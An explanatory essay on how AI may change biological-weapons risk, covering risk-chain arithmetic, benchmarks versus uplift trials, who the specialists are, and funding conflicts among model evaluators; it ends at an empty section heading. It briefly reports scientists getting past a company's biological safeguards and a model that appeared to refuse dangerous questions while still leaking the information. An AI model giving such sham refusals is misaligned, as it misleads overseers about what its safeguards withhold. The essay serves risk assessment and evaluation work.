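# Experts on AI and Biological Risk: Who They Are and How to Judge Their Claims

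## What do AI-biosecurity specialists claim?

Biosecurity is the work of preventing, detecting and limiting the deliberate or accidental release of dangerous organisms or toxins. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) uses the word more narrowly, mainly for deliberate or unauthorised acts, and calls the prevention of accidents biosafety. An AI-biosecurity specialist is someone who works on how AI changes biological risk or its prevention, whatever their original training.

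Specialists' public claims range from narrow (a chatbot outscored virologists on a set of laboratory questions) to large (AI makes a man-made pandemic more likely). Officials take up the larger claims. LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* reported that in October 2026 Ken McCallum, the head of the British security service MI5, said that of all the misuses of AI he would give the most weight to biological weapons, though he added that this was "not yet realised". To judge a statement like that, a listener has to know which AI system the speaker means, who would be using it, and whether the claim is about a test score or real-world conditions.

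### Language models and biological models

A large language model (LLM) is a general AI system that reads and writes text, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A biological AI model is a system trained on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, to predict or design them. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* gives two examples: AlphaFold 3, which predicts how biological molecules fit together, and Evo 2, which models DNA at the scale of whole genomes.

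*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) introduced the usual distinction between the dangers of LLMs and those of biological design tools, Sandbrink's term for AI systems that help design proteins or organisms. He argued that LLMs would mainly give more people access to existing knowledge, while biological design tools would mainly let already skilled people make something worse than they could before. He called both risks largely speculative at the time.

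Evidence about biological models is of little use for judging chatbots, and vice versa. Researchers have used the Evo models to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. The result is striking, but it came from experts using a biological model, so it does not show whether a chatbot helps an amateur. It also does not show that AI can design a new human disease. Chan and colleagues found no published study that had used AI to design a novel human pathogen and then tested it, and they point out that a sequence is not dangerous just because it is unfamiliar. Someone still has to make and test a design to find out whether it does anything, as the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) also stresses.

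A company that runs a chatbot can refuse requests and close accounts, but these remedies do not work for the many biological models that are free to download. In one survey that Chan and colleagues cite, 82.5% of 57 leading tools had at least one open-source component.

The two have begun to overlap, because LLMs can now operate specialised software. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on when models should refuse biological requests, describes a test of how well LLMs use protein design tools. Sandbrink had expected this combination and thought it would bring the higher ceiling within reach of more people.

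### The risk chain

A biological attack causes mass harm only if a series of steps succeeds. In general, someone must intend it, know what to do, obtain the materials, have the practical skill and carry out a release. The disease must then spread, and the public-health response must fail to stop it in time.

Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain through practice and working with others, and that is hard to write down. Sandbrink distinguishes three kinds: muscle memory, such as handling a pipette; small adjustments that laboratories rarely record but could put into words; and know-how spread across several specialities. He expected AI to help little with muscle memory and more with the other two. Specialists disagree about how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think that safety assessments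 rely on it too heavily.

The arithmetic of a chain is multiplication. If p₁ is the chance of the opening step, and each later p is the chance of that step given that all the earlier ones succeeded, then

P(whole chain) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a hypothetical attempt has five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, all five succeed 1 time in 32, or about 3%. If AI makes one step certain, the overall chance doubles to 1 in 16, or about 6%. A journalist could truthfully write that AI had doubled the chance of success, and a sceptic could reply, also truthfully, that the attempt would still fail 15 times in 16. Further AI improvement at that step would not raise the overall chance, which would stay at about 6% until another step became easier.

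Help at several steps compounds. If two of the five steps become certain to succeed, the overall chance of success is 12.5%, and if three do, it is 25%. This matters because most of the specialists interviewed for Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) denied that any single technical step blocks every attempt today. Many compared the defences to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, where the danger comes from holes that line up.

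The invented case also understates the risk in two ways. First, it treats the steps as independent, which real steps are not. If half of all groups were competent at every step and half at none, each step would still have a 50% success rate, but the chance of completing all five would be 50%, not 3.1%. Second, it assumes one route through each step, when some steps have more. If a group can try two independent routes through one step, each with a 50% chance of working, at least one works 75% of the time, and the chance of completing all five steps rises from 3.1% to 4.7%. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) build both corrections into their model in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, and warn that multiplying the steps' probabilities will understate the risk if only one route is counted where several exist.

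Someone who hears that AI has made a step easier needs to know how likely that step was to succeed before, and how hard the other steps still are.

### From a test score to a policy

Specialists make four kinds of claim, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | In plain words | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model answers hard questions | Benchmark scores, ideally beside the scores of human experts |
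| Uplift | People do better with the model | Trials that compare people with and without it |
| Risk | A catastrophe becomes more likely | Estimates for the whole chain, the number of attempts and the harm |
| Policy | Somebody should act | A view of the risk, plus the cost and likely effect of the measure |

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which testers score AI systems and sometimes people. Results from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions, support a capability claim because Anterola and colleagues report that the best models scored about 52% and expert virologists about 22%.

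Uplift is how much better people do a task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise have, usually the internet. Inferring uplift from a benchmark score requires assuming that the user knows what to ask, can tell a good answer from a bad one, can act on the answer, and could not have found the same thing with a search engine. Only a trial with people can test those assumptions. Results so far depend heavily on the task. Zhang and colleagues' *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reported large gains for novices working at a computer, while *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reported a much weaker effect for novices working in a laboratory.

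A model's measured uplift depends on what it is compared with as well as on the model itself. OpenAI's safety policy, as Anterola and colleagues quote it, measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021, so a model could show a large uplift over that baseline but very little over last year's chatbot. Ratios are also hard to interpret without the starting rate, since "twice as likely to succeed" could mean a rise from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%.

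Specialists commonly say that tests could not rule out uplift, which is a weaker claim than saying that a model provides it. According to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for the report carried by AAP, several companies strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because testing "could not rule out" that new models would meaningfully help novices. That finding reflects the limits of the tests and may justify caution, but nobody had shown that novices did better with the models.

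The gap between uplift and risk is even wider. The laboratory trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and its participants did separate tasks without combining them. Any estimate of societal risk has to account for the steps that such a trial omits.

Righetti, a researcher at the non-profit GovAI, estimated how much AI could raise the risk of an epidemic from an attack by an individual or very small group. He assumed that AI would enable an extra 10 in every 100 people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and would also help with satisfactory operational plans. He estimated that the yearly chance of such an epidemic would then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, before any new safeguards. His 90% range for the 1.0% figure is 0.15% to about 13%.

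A trial could in principle measure the 10 points, but the rest of the calculation depends on how many people have the relevant training, how many would try, how many the authorities would stop and how often an outbreak would take hold. Righetti also assumes that AI doubles the share of capable graduates who would make an attempt, and no laboratory study can test an assumption about intent. An advantage of his method is that readers can see and change these guesses, which most public warnings leave out.

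Sceptics, too, have to infer real-world risk from test results. A trial that finds no clear uplift among novices covers only the people, tasks and models it tested. To conclude that AI poses little biological risk, a sceptic must also argue that trained users gain little, that newer systems would not change the result and that the steps the trial did not test will stay hard.

Policy claims depend on judgements about costs and how much risk to accept, which biology alone cannot supply. According to the Congressional Research Service, a group of scientists, AI companies and biotechnology firms wrote to the US Congress in 2026 asking it to make the screening of synthetic DNA orders mandatory. Someone who thinks AI adds little to the risk could still sign that letter, because screening is useful however the customer learned what to order. Sella Nevo, who directs the Center on AI, Security, and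 Technology at the research organisation RAND, argues in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* for building preventive measures now, while admitting that nobody knows exactly how fast AI's biological abilities will advance. However severe the risk, that argument is sound only if the measures are cheap and effective.

In practice the four appear together. The executive summary of the Belfer Center paper discusses what LLMs can help users do, then the lowering of barriers, then licensed auditors for advanced models, and gives no probability for any of it.

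### Novices, trained biologists and states

Novices have little or no laboratory training. Trained biologists already have the skills and often have legitimate access to a laboratory. States can add money, secrecy, staff and time. AI could help all three, but at different steps in making and using a biological weapon.

An LLM could make the largest relative difference to novices because they have the most to learn, but they also have the least skill in the practical steps. According to Chan and colleagues, trained biologists are more likely to gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting than fundamentally new competence. Filippa Lentzos, a specialist in science and international security at King's College London, similarly says that AI amplifies the expertise people already have and does not remove the need for it. Her view appears in Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente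 cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian summary of reporting by the Guardian. According to the same article, experts' more immediate concern is organisations that already have the resources.

States already have substantial capabilities, so their relative gain from AI may be small, though Chan and colleagues note that even a modest improvement could matter more in a well-equipped programme. States have sometimes held back for reasons other than a lack of knowledge. Sandbrink points out that the United States left the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans because they had a short shelf life and might harm its own troops. AI could affect a government in that position most by changing whether it thinks such weapons are worth having.

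People with less training are individually less capable, but there are many more of them. Righetti's model includes about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology and about 20 million with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering. A small change in what the larger group can do may therefore outweigh a big change in the smaller one, which is partly why so much testing has concentrated on novices. It also means that two specialists can seem to agree while holding quite different views, if one worries about amateurs with chatbots and the other about professionals with design tools.

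A person's scientific skill doesn't show whether they intend harm. According to the Congressional Research Service, the AI company Anthropic reported in September 2026 that "working scientists" had got past its biological safeguards, but did not assert that they meant harm. Some of the work Digi24 describes resembles research that legitimate laboratories do to prepare for pandemics.

### Why there is no record to check against

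Cybersecurity specialists also disagree, but they can check their claims against data. The FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion, and researchers can also use breach reports and databases of software flaws. With this data, they can tell when a forecast of attacks was badly wrong.

Biology has nothing comparable. The few historical attacks differ widely in who carried them out and how, and Anterola and colleagues put the modern rate of successful sophisticated attacks at effectively zero. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), from the US National Academies, also found a "distinct lack of empirical data" on the risks of AI-enabled biological tools. Known cases are seldom conclusive. In 2025 police in India investigated an alleged plot whose suspects had consulted chatbots about a toxin, but it remains unclear whether the answers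 helped them. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports no public evidence that any AI agent has started a biological-weapons project on its own.

A record with no attacks is good news, but it does little to show which forecast is right. Righetti's two central figures for the yearly chance of an epidemic attack are 0.15% and 1.0%. Although the second is nearly seven times higher, ten years without such an attack would be about 98.5% likely under the first and still about 90% likely under the second. Ten quiet years would therefore only slightly favour the lower figure, and the technology would have changed by then.

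With so few cases to go on, specialists have to rely on judgement, and they have tried to make it more rigorous. Righetti asked six subject experts and five superforecasters, generalists with a proven record in forecasting tournaments, to review his model. In their median estimates, the yearly chance rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. These figures were fairly close to his own, with wide ranges around both. Their finding his numbers reasonable is somewhat reassuring, but they had the same handful of cases to go on as he did.

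## Who are the specialists, and what qualifies them?

The people who make these judgements came to the subject at different times and from different jobs. Most of them know a few steps of the risk chain from their own work and have learned about the others from colleagues.

### How the field formed

The first specialists in biological risk worked in arms control. Several major powers ran biological weapons programmes in the twentieth century. In 1969 Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist, helped persuade President Nixon to give up the American programme, and in 1972 governments agreed to ban such weapons in the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union joined the convention but secretly kept a huge programme going. Westerners learned much of what they know about it from people who had worked in it, such as Ken Alibek, a senior manager who moved to the United States in 1992.

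In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The attack brought many doctors, microbiologists and public-health officials into biodefence. The FBI eventually blamed Bruce Ivins, an anthrax specialist who was already working at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory when the letters were sent. He died before any trial.

Ten years later, virologists were arguing over whether new experiments on H5N1 bird flu were too dangerous to do, or at least to publish in full. In a background paper for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), Hamza Chaudhry sees the dispute as the point when policymakers became alert to the risk that others could misuse legitimate research.

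Few AI specialists worked in this field before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former UN weapons inspector, briefed White House officials on what a chatbot could do, and the British government set up what is now the AI Security Institute. SecureBio, a non-profit in Boston, began testing AI because the companies building it wanted help understanding what their models could do in biology. Its first AI director, the cell biologist Seth Donoughe, announced in *When AI outgrows our best scientists* that he was leaving for RAND. In a note added to the announcement, his colleague Ben Mueller recalled that they had to set up the work while it was already getting under way.

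The question of how chatbots affect biological risk is about four years old, so nobody has had a long career studying it. In December 2024, the review *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* still described the existing studies as "nascent, often speculative in nature" or limited in their methods.

Yong-Bee Lim, another contributor to the Federation of American Scientists report, writes that "biosecurity" used to mean keeping dangerous materials, equipment and knowledge in authorised hands, but that in some places it now also covers health security and public health. So two people who call themselves biosecurity experts may have trained for quite different jobs.

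### Who does what in 2026

| Group | What they know at first hand | Steps of the chain this covers | What they take from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists and synthetic biologists | Growing, altering and building organisms | Knowledge, materials, practical skill | Intent, release, what AI models can do |
| Historians and social scientists of weapons programmes | Archives, and interviews with former weapons scientists | Intent, and how past programmes gained or lost skill | Current biology, AI |
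| Health-security policy analysts | Law, government, disease control | Access to materials, spread, the public-health response | Laboratory detail, AI test results |
| AI evaluators | How models score, and sometimes how people do with them | Knowledge, part of practical skill | Intent, release, spread |
| AI companies' staff | Unreleased models, safeguards, users' attempts at misuse | Knowledge, some signs of intent | Most of the physical steps |
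| Forecasters | Turning evidence into probabilities | None directly; they combine all of them | Every fact about biology and AI |

Virologists and synthetic biologists (who redesign organisms or build them from synthetic DNA) know what goes wrong in a laboratory. But their experience comes from legitimate research, so they have seen only part of what an attack would need. Jens Kuhn, who has been closer to weapons work than most, directs virology as a contractor at a US government high-containment laboratory. He was also the first Western scientist with permission to work at Vektor, a former Soviet weapons facility in Siberia. These details come from the committee biographies for the National Academies' *Assessing and Navigating Biosecurity Concerns and Benefits of Artificial Intelligence Use*, the project that produced *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*.

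Kuhn also helped to write a history of the Soviet programme, though historians and social scientists usually do that kind of work. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, for example, interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists for her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). A veteran of the Soviet programme may know one department well and little about the rest. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that many Soviet scientists sincerely believed they were working on vaccines. Historians and social scientists have also drawn most of their lessons from large state organisations that operated long before chatbots existed, and it is uncertain how well those lessons apply to a small group today.

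Health-security policy analysts work on screening DNA orders, spotting outbreaks and organising the response. Some have done the jobs they write about. Cassidy Nelson worked as a doctor in communicable disease control in Australia before she took over biosecurity policy at Moulange's think tank, according to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *CLTR appoints Dr Cassidy Nelson as Head of Biosecurity Policy*. Others have different backgrounds. In 2022 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy supported five biosecurity fellows in US government departments and think tanks. Two had master's degrees in public health or infectious disease, and the others were a physician, a lawyer specialising in arms control and a writer on health. The lawyer may well know more than any virologist about whether a screening law would work, but she would have to ask a virologist how hard a laboratory step is.

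Much policy writing consists of asking specialists in this way. Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, reviews the latest developments partly by interviewing specialists. She reports, for instance, that several of them want governments to decide how much risk they will accept before relying on more tests. Her summary of their judgement is capable, but she does not name them, so an official who reads it cannot look up who they are.

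AI evaluators are often former laboratory scientists. Jasper Götting, Donoughe's successor at SecureBio, has a doctorate in virology from Hannover Medical School, according to his profile at MATS, a research training programme. His colleague Nelly Mak wrote hers on the natural hosts of viruses that pass from animals to people (MATS, *Nelly Mak*). They write tests with help from a network of outside specialists. Staff at Active Site, a research group, ran the mid-2025 laboratory trial with novices. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* used that trial to test forecasters. Stephanie Guerra, a molecular biologist who previously worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, leads RAND's work on AI and biology. The UK AI Security Institute works with companies under voluntary agreements, and Moulange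 considers it by far the strongest of the national institutes.

These few teams have wide influence. Mueller claims that all the leading AI companies and major government AI agencies work with SecureBio's AI group. The European Commission has hired a consortium that includes SecureBio to develop biological tests for the EU's AI Act, and SecureBio (2026) says it already had a contract with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its staff also briefed US export-control advisers in 2025, according to SecureBio's review of that year. If an AI company and two governments all conclude that a model is dangerous, they may have relied on tests written by the same people.

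AI companies' staff can see things that outsiders cannot, such as unreleased models and conversations in which users attempt misuse. Samantha Arnett investigates possible chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse at OpenAI. She has a doctorate in bio-organic chemistry and held several US national-security posts, according to the committee biographies for the National Academies' *Strengthening Preparedness Against Novel Biological Threat Agents Enabled Through Artificial Intelligence*. A company may employ someone to cover all four kinds of misuse without testing for all four. Moulange complained that companies often promise to prevent all four and then acknowledge, more quietly, that they test only for the biological kind.

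Forecasters don't need to know any biology. Superforecasters are practiced at weighing evidence and estimating probabilities from it, mostly on geopolitical questions. They can combine the steps of the chain sensibly but still rely on someone else's mistake about one of them.

### Doing the work and talking about it

In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish two abilities that people usually treat as one. Contributory expertise is the ability to do a field's work, such as growing viruses in virology. Interactional expertise is the ability to discuss that work competently with practitioners without being able to do it. People acquire interactional expertise through long conversation with practitioners, not through reading alone.

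Collins, a sociologist, tested the idea on himself. He had spent decades among the physicists who search for gravitational waves, and in 2006 he and one of those physicists wrote answers to the same technical questions. Nine researchers from the field then compared the answers. Seven could not tell which were Collins's, and the other two thought he was the physicist.

In AI and biology, nobody has contributory expertise in the whole risk chain, since that would require having carried out an attack. A virologist has it for laboratory steps, an evaluator for designing tests, and a policy analyst perhaps for drafting law. Each is at best an interactional expert on everything else. Interactional expertise is often enough. For example, an official deciding whether to require DNA screening has to combine what several kinds of specialist know, but does not need to be able to grow a virus. Interactional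 expertise is much weaker support for a claim that a laboratory step has become easy. Someone making that claim needs experience of the step or a study of people attempting it.

People who have done the work and people who can only talk about it fluently sound alike. If physicists could not pick out the sociologist, a journalist has little chance of telling the two apart in an interview, so the speaker's career is a better guide.

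Hands-on experience can mislead too. Donoughe, who spent 16 years as a research biologist, says that when his group studied scientists carefully, the scientists tended to overestimate their own abilities, how much they agreed with one another, and how hard it is to write down what they know. He concludes that tacit knowledge matters less than many people think. He gives no figures, and his group's main business is turning scientists' knowledge into written tests, so sceptics can reasonably ask for the data. His account is still a reasonable warning against assuming that a virologist must be right about what would stop a beginner.

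### Is there a licence?

No country appears to license AI-biosecurity specialists, and no professional body appears to accredit them. Related occupations have formal checks. Medical boards license doctors, associations such as ABSA International certify biosafety officers, and American laboratories must register with the government before they work on the most dangerous pathogens. These checks cover safe practice in a clinic or laboratory, not whether a person can judge what an AI model adds to biological risk. Newcomers can apply for fellowships, including one on AI and biology run by ERA, an AI safety training programme, but anyone can work in the field without one.

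Degrees do not settle who is a specialist either, because no single degree covers all the relevant knowledge. Of the 12 people on the committee behind *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, seven have doctorates in biology or medicine, four in computer science and one in applied mathematics. The 15 members of Arnett's committee include an ethicist and an epidemiologist. None of these 27 people lists a qualification in AI biosecurity. Neither a doctorate in virology nor one in computer science is evidence that its holder understands both how an LLM performs and how laboratory work is done. Much of the evidence about intent is classified, so only people with a security clearance can see it.

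Knowledge also goes out of date. Moulange says he still meets biosecurity and security-studies experts at conferences who call tacit knowledge an insurmountable barrier and have never heard of the Virology Capabilities Test. These experts can't have taken the test into account, though someone who knew about it could reasonably remain unconvinced, since it consists of written questions.

Oliver Stephenson, who also wrote for the Federation of American Scientists report, thinks few people work across both subjects because it is hard to keep up with two fast-moving fields. The same names therefore recur. The people Righetti consulted for his estimate of epidemic risk included Kuhn, Donoughe, Nelson and Moulange, as well as Jassi Pannu, the physician among Open Philanthropy's 2022 fellows. Two estimates that agree may draw on some of the same advisers.

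### Who gets counted as an expert

No register of specialists exists, so researchers who survey the field have to decide who belongs to it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the largest survey so far, which dates from 2025 and included 46 experts. The organisers found participants among the faculty of top-ranked molecular biology laboratories, members of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, attendees of major workshops on AI and biosecurity, and researchers at biosecurity think tanks.

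| Expertise that participants reported | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both biosecurity and wet-lab biology | 27 | 59% |
| Biosecurity only | 11 | 24% |
| Wet-lab biology only | 8 | 17% |

Wet-lab biology is experimental work done at the bench rather than on a computer. Of the experts, 78% had doctorates. The most common areas of study were biology (46%) and medicine (26%). A little over a quarter had studied other subjects, including social science and computing.

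Of the 46 experts, 35 reported expertise in wet-lab biology, so the group does not fit some sceptics' suspicion that warnings about AI come from people with no laboratory experience. But the experts described their own expertise, and nobody tested it. Wet-lab biology is also a very broad category. It includes both people who have spent their careers on yeast and people who work with dangerous viruses, and the two would know quite different things about the risk chain.

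Neither category is AI, which is an obvious gap. The organisers recruited at AI-biosecurity workshops, so some participants must have known a good deal about AI, but a reader cannot tell how many. Limited knowledge of AI may partly explain why most participants expected AI to take until after 2030 to match a strong team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, when one model could do so within months of the survey.

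Recruitment could also have biased the sample. People who attend workshops on AI and biosecurity, or work at biosecurity think tanks, have usually already decided that the problem deserves their time. Laboratory heads and engineering biologists, who have not made that choice, may partly offset this. Comparing the two groups would be a natural check, but only eight participants are wet-lab specialists without a biosecurity background, too few to show whether such people think differently. The organisers could not have drawn a random sample, because nobody has a list of the whole field.

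Some of the people who ran the survey belong to the same circle of specialists. Donoughe and another SecureBio scientist, Jon Sanders, co-wrote the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), and SecureBio built the troubleshooting test that the survey asked about. This subject would be hard to study without such people. Another co-author, Philip Tetlock, is a psychologist known for measuring how badly experts can predict.

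### One biography: Richard Moulange

In an interview recorded in January 2026 for 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Wiblin introduced Moulange as "one of the world's top experts" on biological catastrophes that AI might enable. Moulange's career is well documented, so readers can compare the label with what he has done.

Moulange trained in statistics and machine learning. As a doctoral student at Cambridge, he applied AI to medicine, especially cancer genomics, and wanted to make systems that would work in more than one hospital, according to *Richard Moulange*, a profile from the university's Centre for Science and Policy. His academic interests included how models perform on data unlike their training data. This is contributory expertise, and it bears closely on biological AI models. Whether a system such as Evo 2 can design anything that works beyond the genomes it was trained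 on is a version of the same problem. His published profiles mention no laboratory work on viruses and no earlier career in intelligence or weapons control.

His jobs have been in policy. In 2023 he spent a summer at GovAI, where he recalls being the only fellow working on biology, and co-wrote papers on open-source AI and the governance of biological design tools, according to an earlier Federation of American Scientists profile. He then managed research for an ERA fellowship, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Richard Moulange*, and worked for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, at first as a contractor. He contributed to the International AI Safety Report, and since the interview he has been seconded to the UK government. This record is good evidence of interactional expertise across the field and contributory expertise in policy, because several organisations that could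 judge his work chose to use it. It does not show how often his assessments have been right.

The label adds the opinion of Wiblin, an interviewer. He told listeners straight away that his wife works with Moulange and had co-written some of the papers they were about to discuss. He deserves credit for saying so, but listeners can't treat the label as an independent assessment. It would be hard to interpret even from a disinterested host, because nobody ranks these specialists and "top" doesn't specify which part of the subject the person is good at.

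Judging Moulange's claims one at a time is more informative. His discussion of the bacteriophages that researchers designed with Evo 2 is close to his doctoral work. He relies on SecureBio's test to argue that tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than people thought, but he concedes that a written test cannot easily cover physical skills. On whether anyone wants to use biological weapons strategically, he cites a former RAND specialist who told a Senate committee that classified evidence exists. Moulange has not seen that evidence, and he says that such things are very hard for outsiders to know.

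Moulange made at least one slip. When Wiblin asked whether a certain toxin counted as a biological weapon because bacteria make it, Moulange said yes, although the toxin comes from a plant. One wrong word in a three-hour conversation has little bearing on his policy work, but this one was in the part of the subject furthest from his training.

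## Who pays them, and does it bias what they say?

Moulange's employer, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, has received more than $5 million from Open Philanthropy, which also funded the 2022 biosecurity fellows. So have SecureBio and RAND, where several of the other specialists work or have worked.

### One large funder

Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. When it announced the new name, it said it had helped the couple give more than $4 billion to causes including biosecurity, malaria and farm animals (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Biosecurity accounts for a small part of that, with over 140 grants worth more than $260 million, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of the funder's biosecurity page.

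The table gives examples from Open Philanthropy's grants database, Good Ventures' page on its gift to RAND, and Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*.

| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | Biosecurity, at its president's discretion | $14,000,000 |
| Council on Strategic Risks | Fellowships, policy work, running costs | $6,530,000 |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | General support | $5,119,246 |
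| Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense | General support | $4,600,000 |
| SecureBio | General support | $4,000,000 |
| Technology policy fellowship, 2022 | Training and placements for 15 fellows in AI or biosecurity | $2,869,940 |
| Brown University | Pandemic Center | $450,000 |
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Scholars programme | $86,981 |

SecureBio has had several grants. The four on Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support* add up to about $9.4 million.

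How much a grant matters depends on the recipient's other funding. RAND is large and has many government contracts, so it would survive without $14 million, though that much can pay for most of a new team. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which advises Washington on AI, depended almost entirely on Open Philanthropy in 2023. The center had received $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021.

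### The fellows in Congress

Those Georgetown figures come from Politico's investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was using a non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, to pay the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators who led on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. American law lets non-profits pay for staff this way, and other groups, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, do it too.

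The AI researchers Politico quoted objected mainly to the funder's priorities. Deborah Raji, of the University of California, Berkeley, said a focus on existential dangers would distract lawmakers from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. She also feared that Open Philanthropy's experts would push to require licences for building advanced AI, which she thought would entrench companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown, called the catastrophic scenarios "speculative science fiction" and asked what evidence supported them.

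Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, had a different complaint, that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. Open Philanthropy had close ties to the AI industry. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, one of Open Philanthropy's senior staff sat on Anthropic's board, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president.

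Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, called the idea that money motivated its funders or grantees "misguided". He said the organisation also supported people who did not share its concerns about catastrophe, and that the regulations in question would cost the biggest companies most. Moskovitz promised to put any return on his Anthropic investment into philanthropy. Horizon's director said he did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. However, Politico found a 2022 Open Philanthropy document that said the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", but also that it valued ideological diversity.

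Politico showed that one funder had paid for a lot of access, but it did not identify a fellow who had misreported any science. A spokesperson for one of the three senators said that the senator's biosecurity fellow had little to do with AI policy. Raji and Venkatasubramanian also had a professional interest in which risks Congress discussed, since they work on the harms they wanted it to address. Neither side's interests settle whether AI raises biological risk, which was not really the subject of the article.

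Horizon has grown since then. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, and Horizon has placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Many of its members worry about catastrophic risks.) Some fellows have published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI, so any selection that takes place has not made the fellows' opinions uniform.

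### More money, from more places

By 2026 specialists had more sources of funding. Across all its causes, Coefficient Giving directed over $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, and more than twice that in the first ten and a half months of 2025. Its biosecurity team said in a *Request for Proposals* that closed in May 2026 that it expected to direct more than $100 million that year, over a third of the total given in the summary on the team's page. Governments have also become customers. SecureBio, for example, has European and American government contracts.

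In 2026 SecureBio also accepted $17.2 million from the OpenAI Foundation, nearly twice the combined value of those four Open Philanthropy grants. The foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI, and their boards are almost identical. The money is for SecureBio's detection division, which looks for signs of new outbreaks in wastewater and nasal swabs. SecureBio's other division tests AI models, including OpenAI's.

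SecureBio said the grant gives neither OpenAI nor its foundation any formal control over what SecureBio's staff say about models. The two divisions have separate leaders and budgets. Even so, the SecureBio staff member who had worked on the grant openly said that the testers might soften their criticism in the hope of more money for their colleagues. Donations from Anthropic's employees raise the same concern, because SecureBio tests Anthropic's models too.

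### When the company pays for its own test

AI companies also pay SecureBio for the tests themselves. In 2026 SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had covered its costs for assessing GPT-5.5. SecureBio had access to two unreleased versions of the model from 2 to 9 April. It reported that the model had outscored every human expert on its question-based tests, and that results on tasks the model carried out itself were strong but less conclusive. SecureBio also criticised the model's safeguards, because on several tests the model appeared to refuse dangerous questions but did not really withhold the information.

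SecureBio published this criticism of OpenAI while the foundation was still deciding on the $17.2 million. That is good evidence against the crudest worry, that the customer buys silence. But it is only one case, and SecureBio picked it. The staff member who wrote about the grant was more worried that judgments would gradually become more generous without anyone asking for it, and one critical report can't rule that out.

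Under SecureBio's published rules, payment may never depend on the result, and the testers choose their own methods. In every public report, SecureBio must disclose any funding for the assessment and whether the testers had too little access to the model. Apollo Research, another group that evaluates AI models, is stricter on one point, because it charges companies a market rate for evaluations but takes no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. That rule would exclude a $17.2 million grant from OpenAI itself, but it is debatable whether it would exclude one from a foundation with nearly the same board.

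AI companies pay for some of SecureBio's assessments of their models, and the reports disclose which ones. An outsider could therefore check whether SecureBio's assessments are more favorable when the company pays. That would be more informative than any conflict-of-interest policy, although the comparison would be fair only if the models were similar.

It is also unclear which way the money would bias testers. Companies decide who gets early access to their next model, which gives testers a reason to be lenient. But groups that test for danger attract attention, contracts and grants when they find it.

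### The missing control groups

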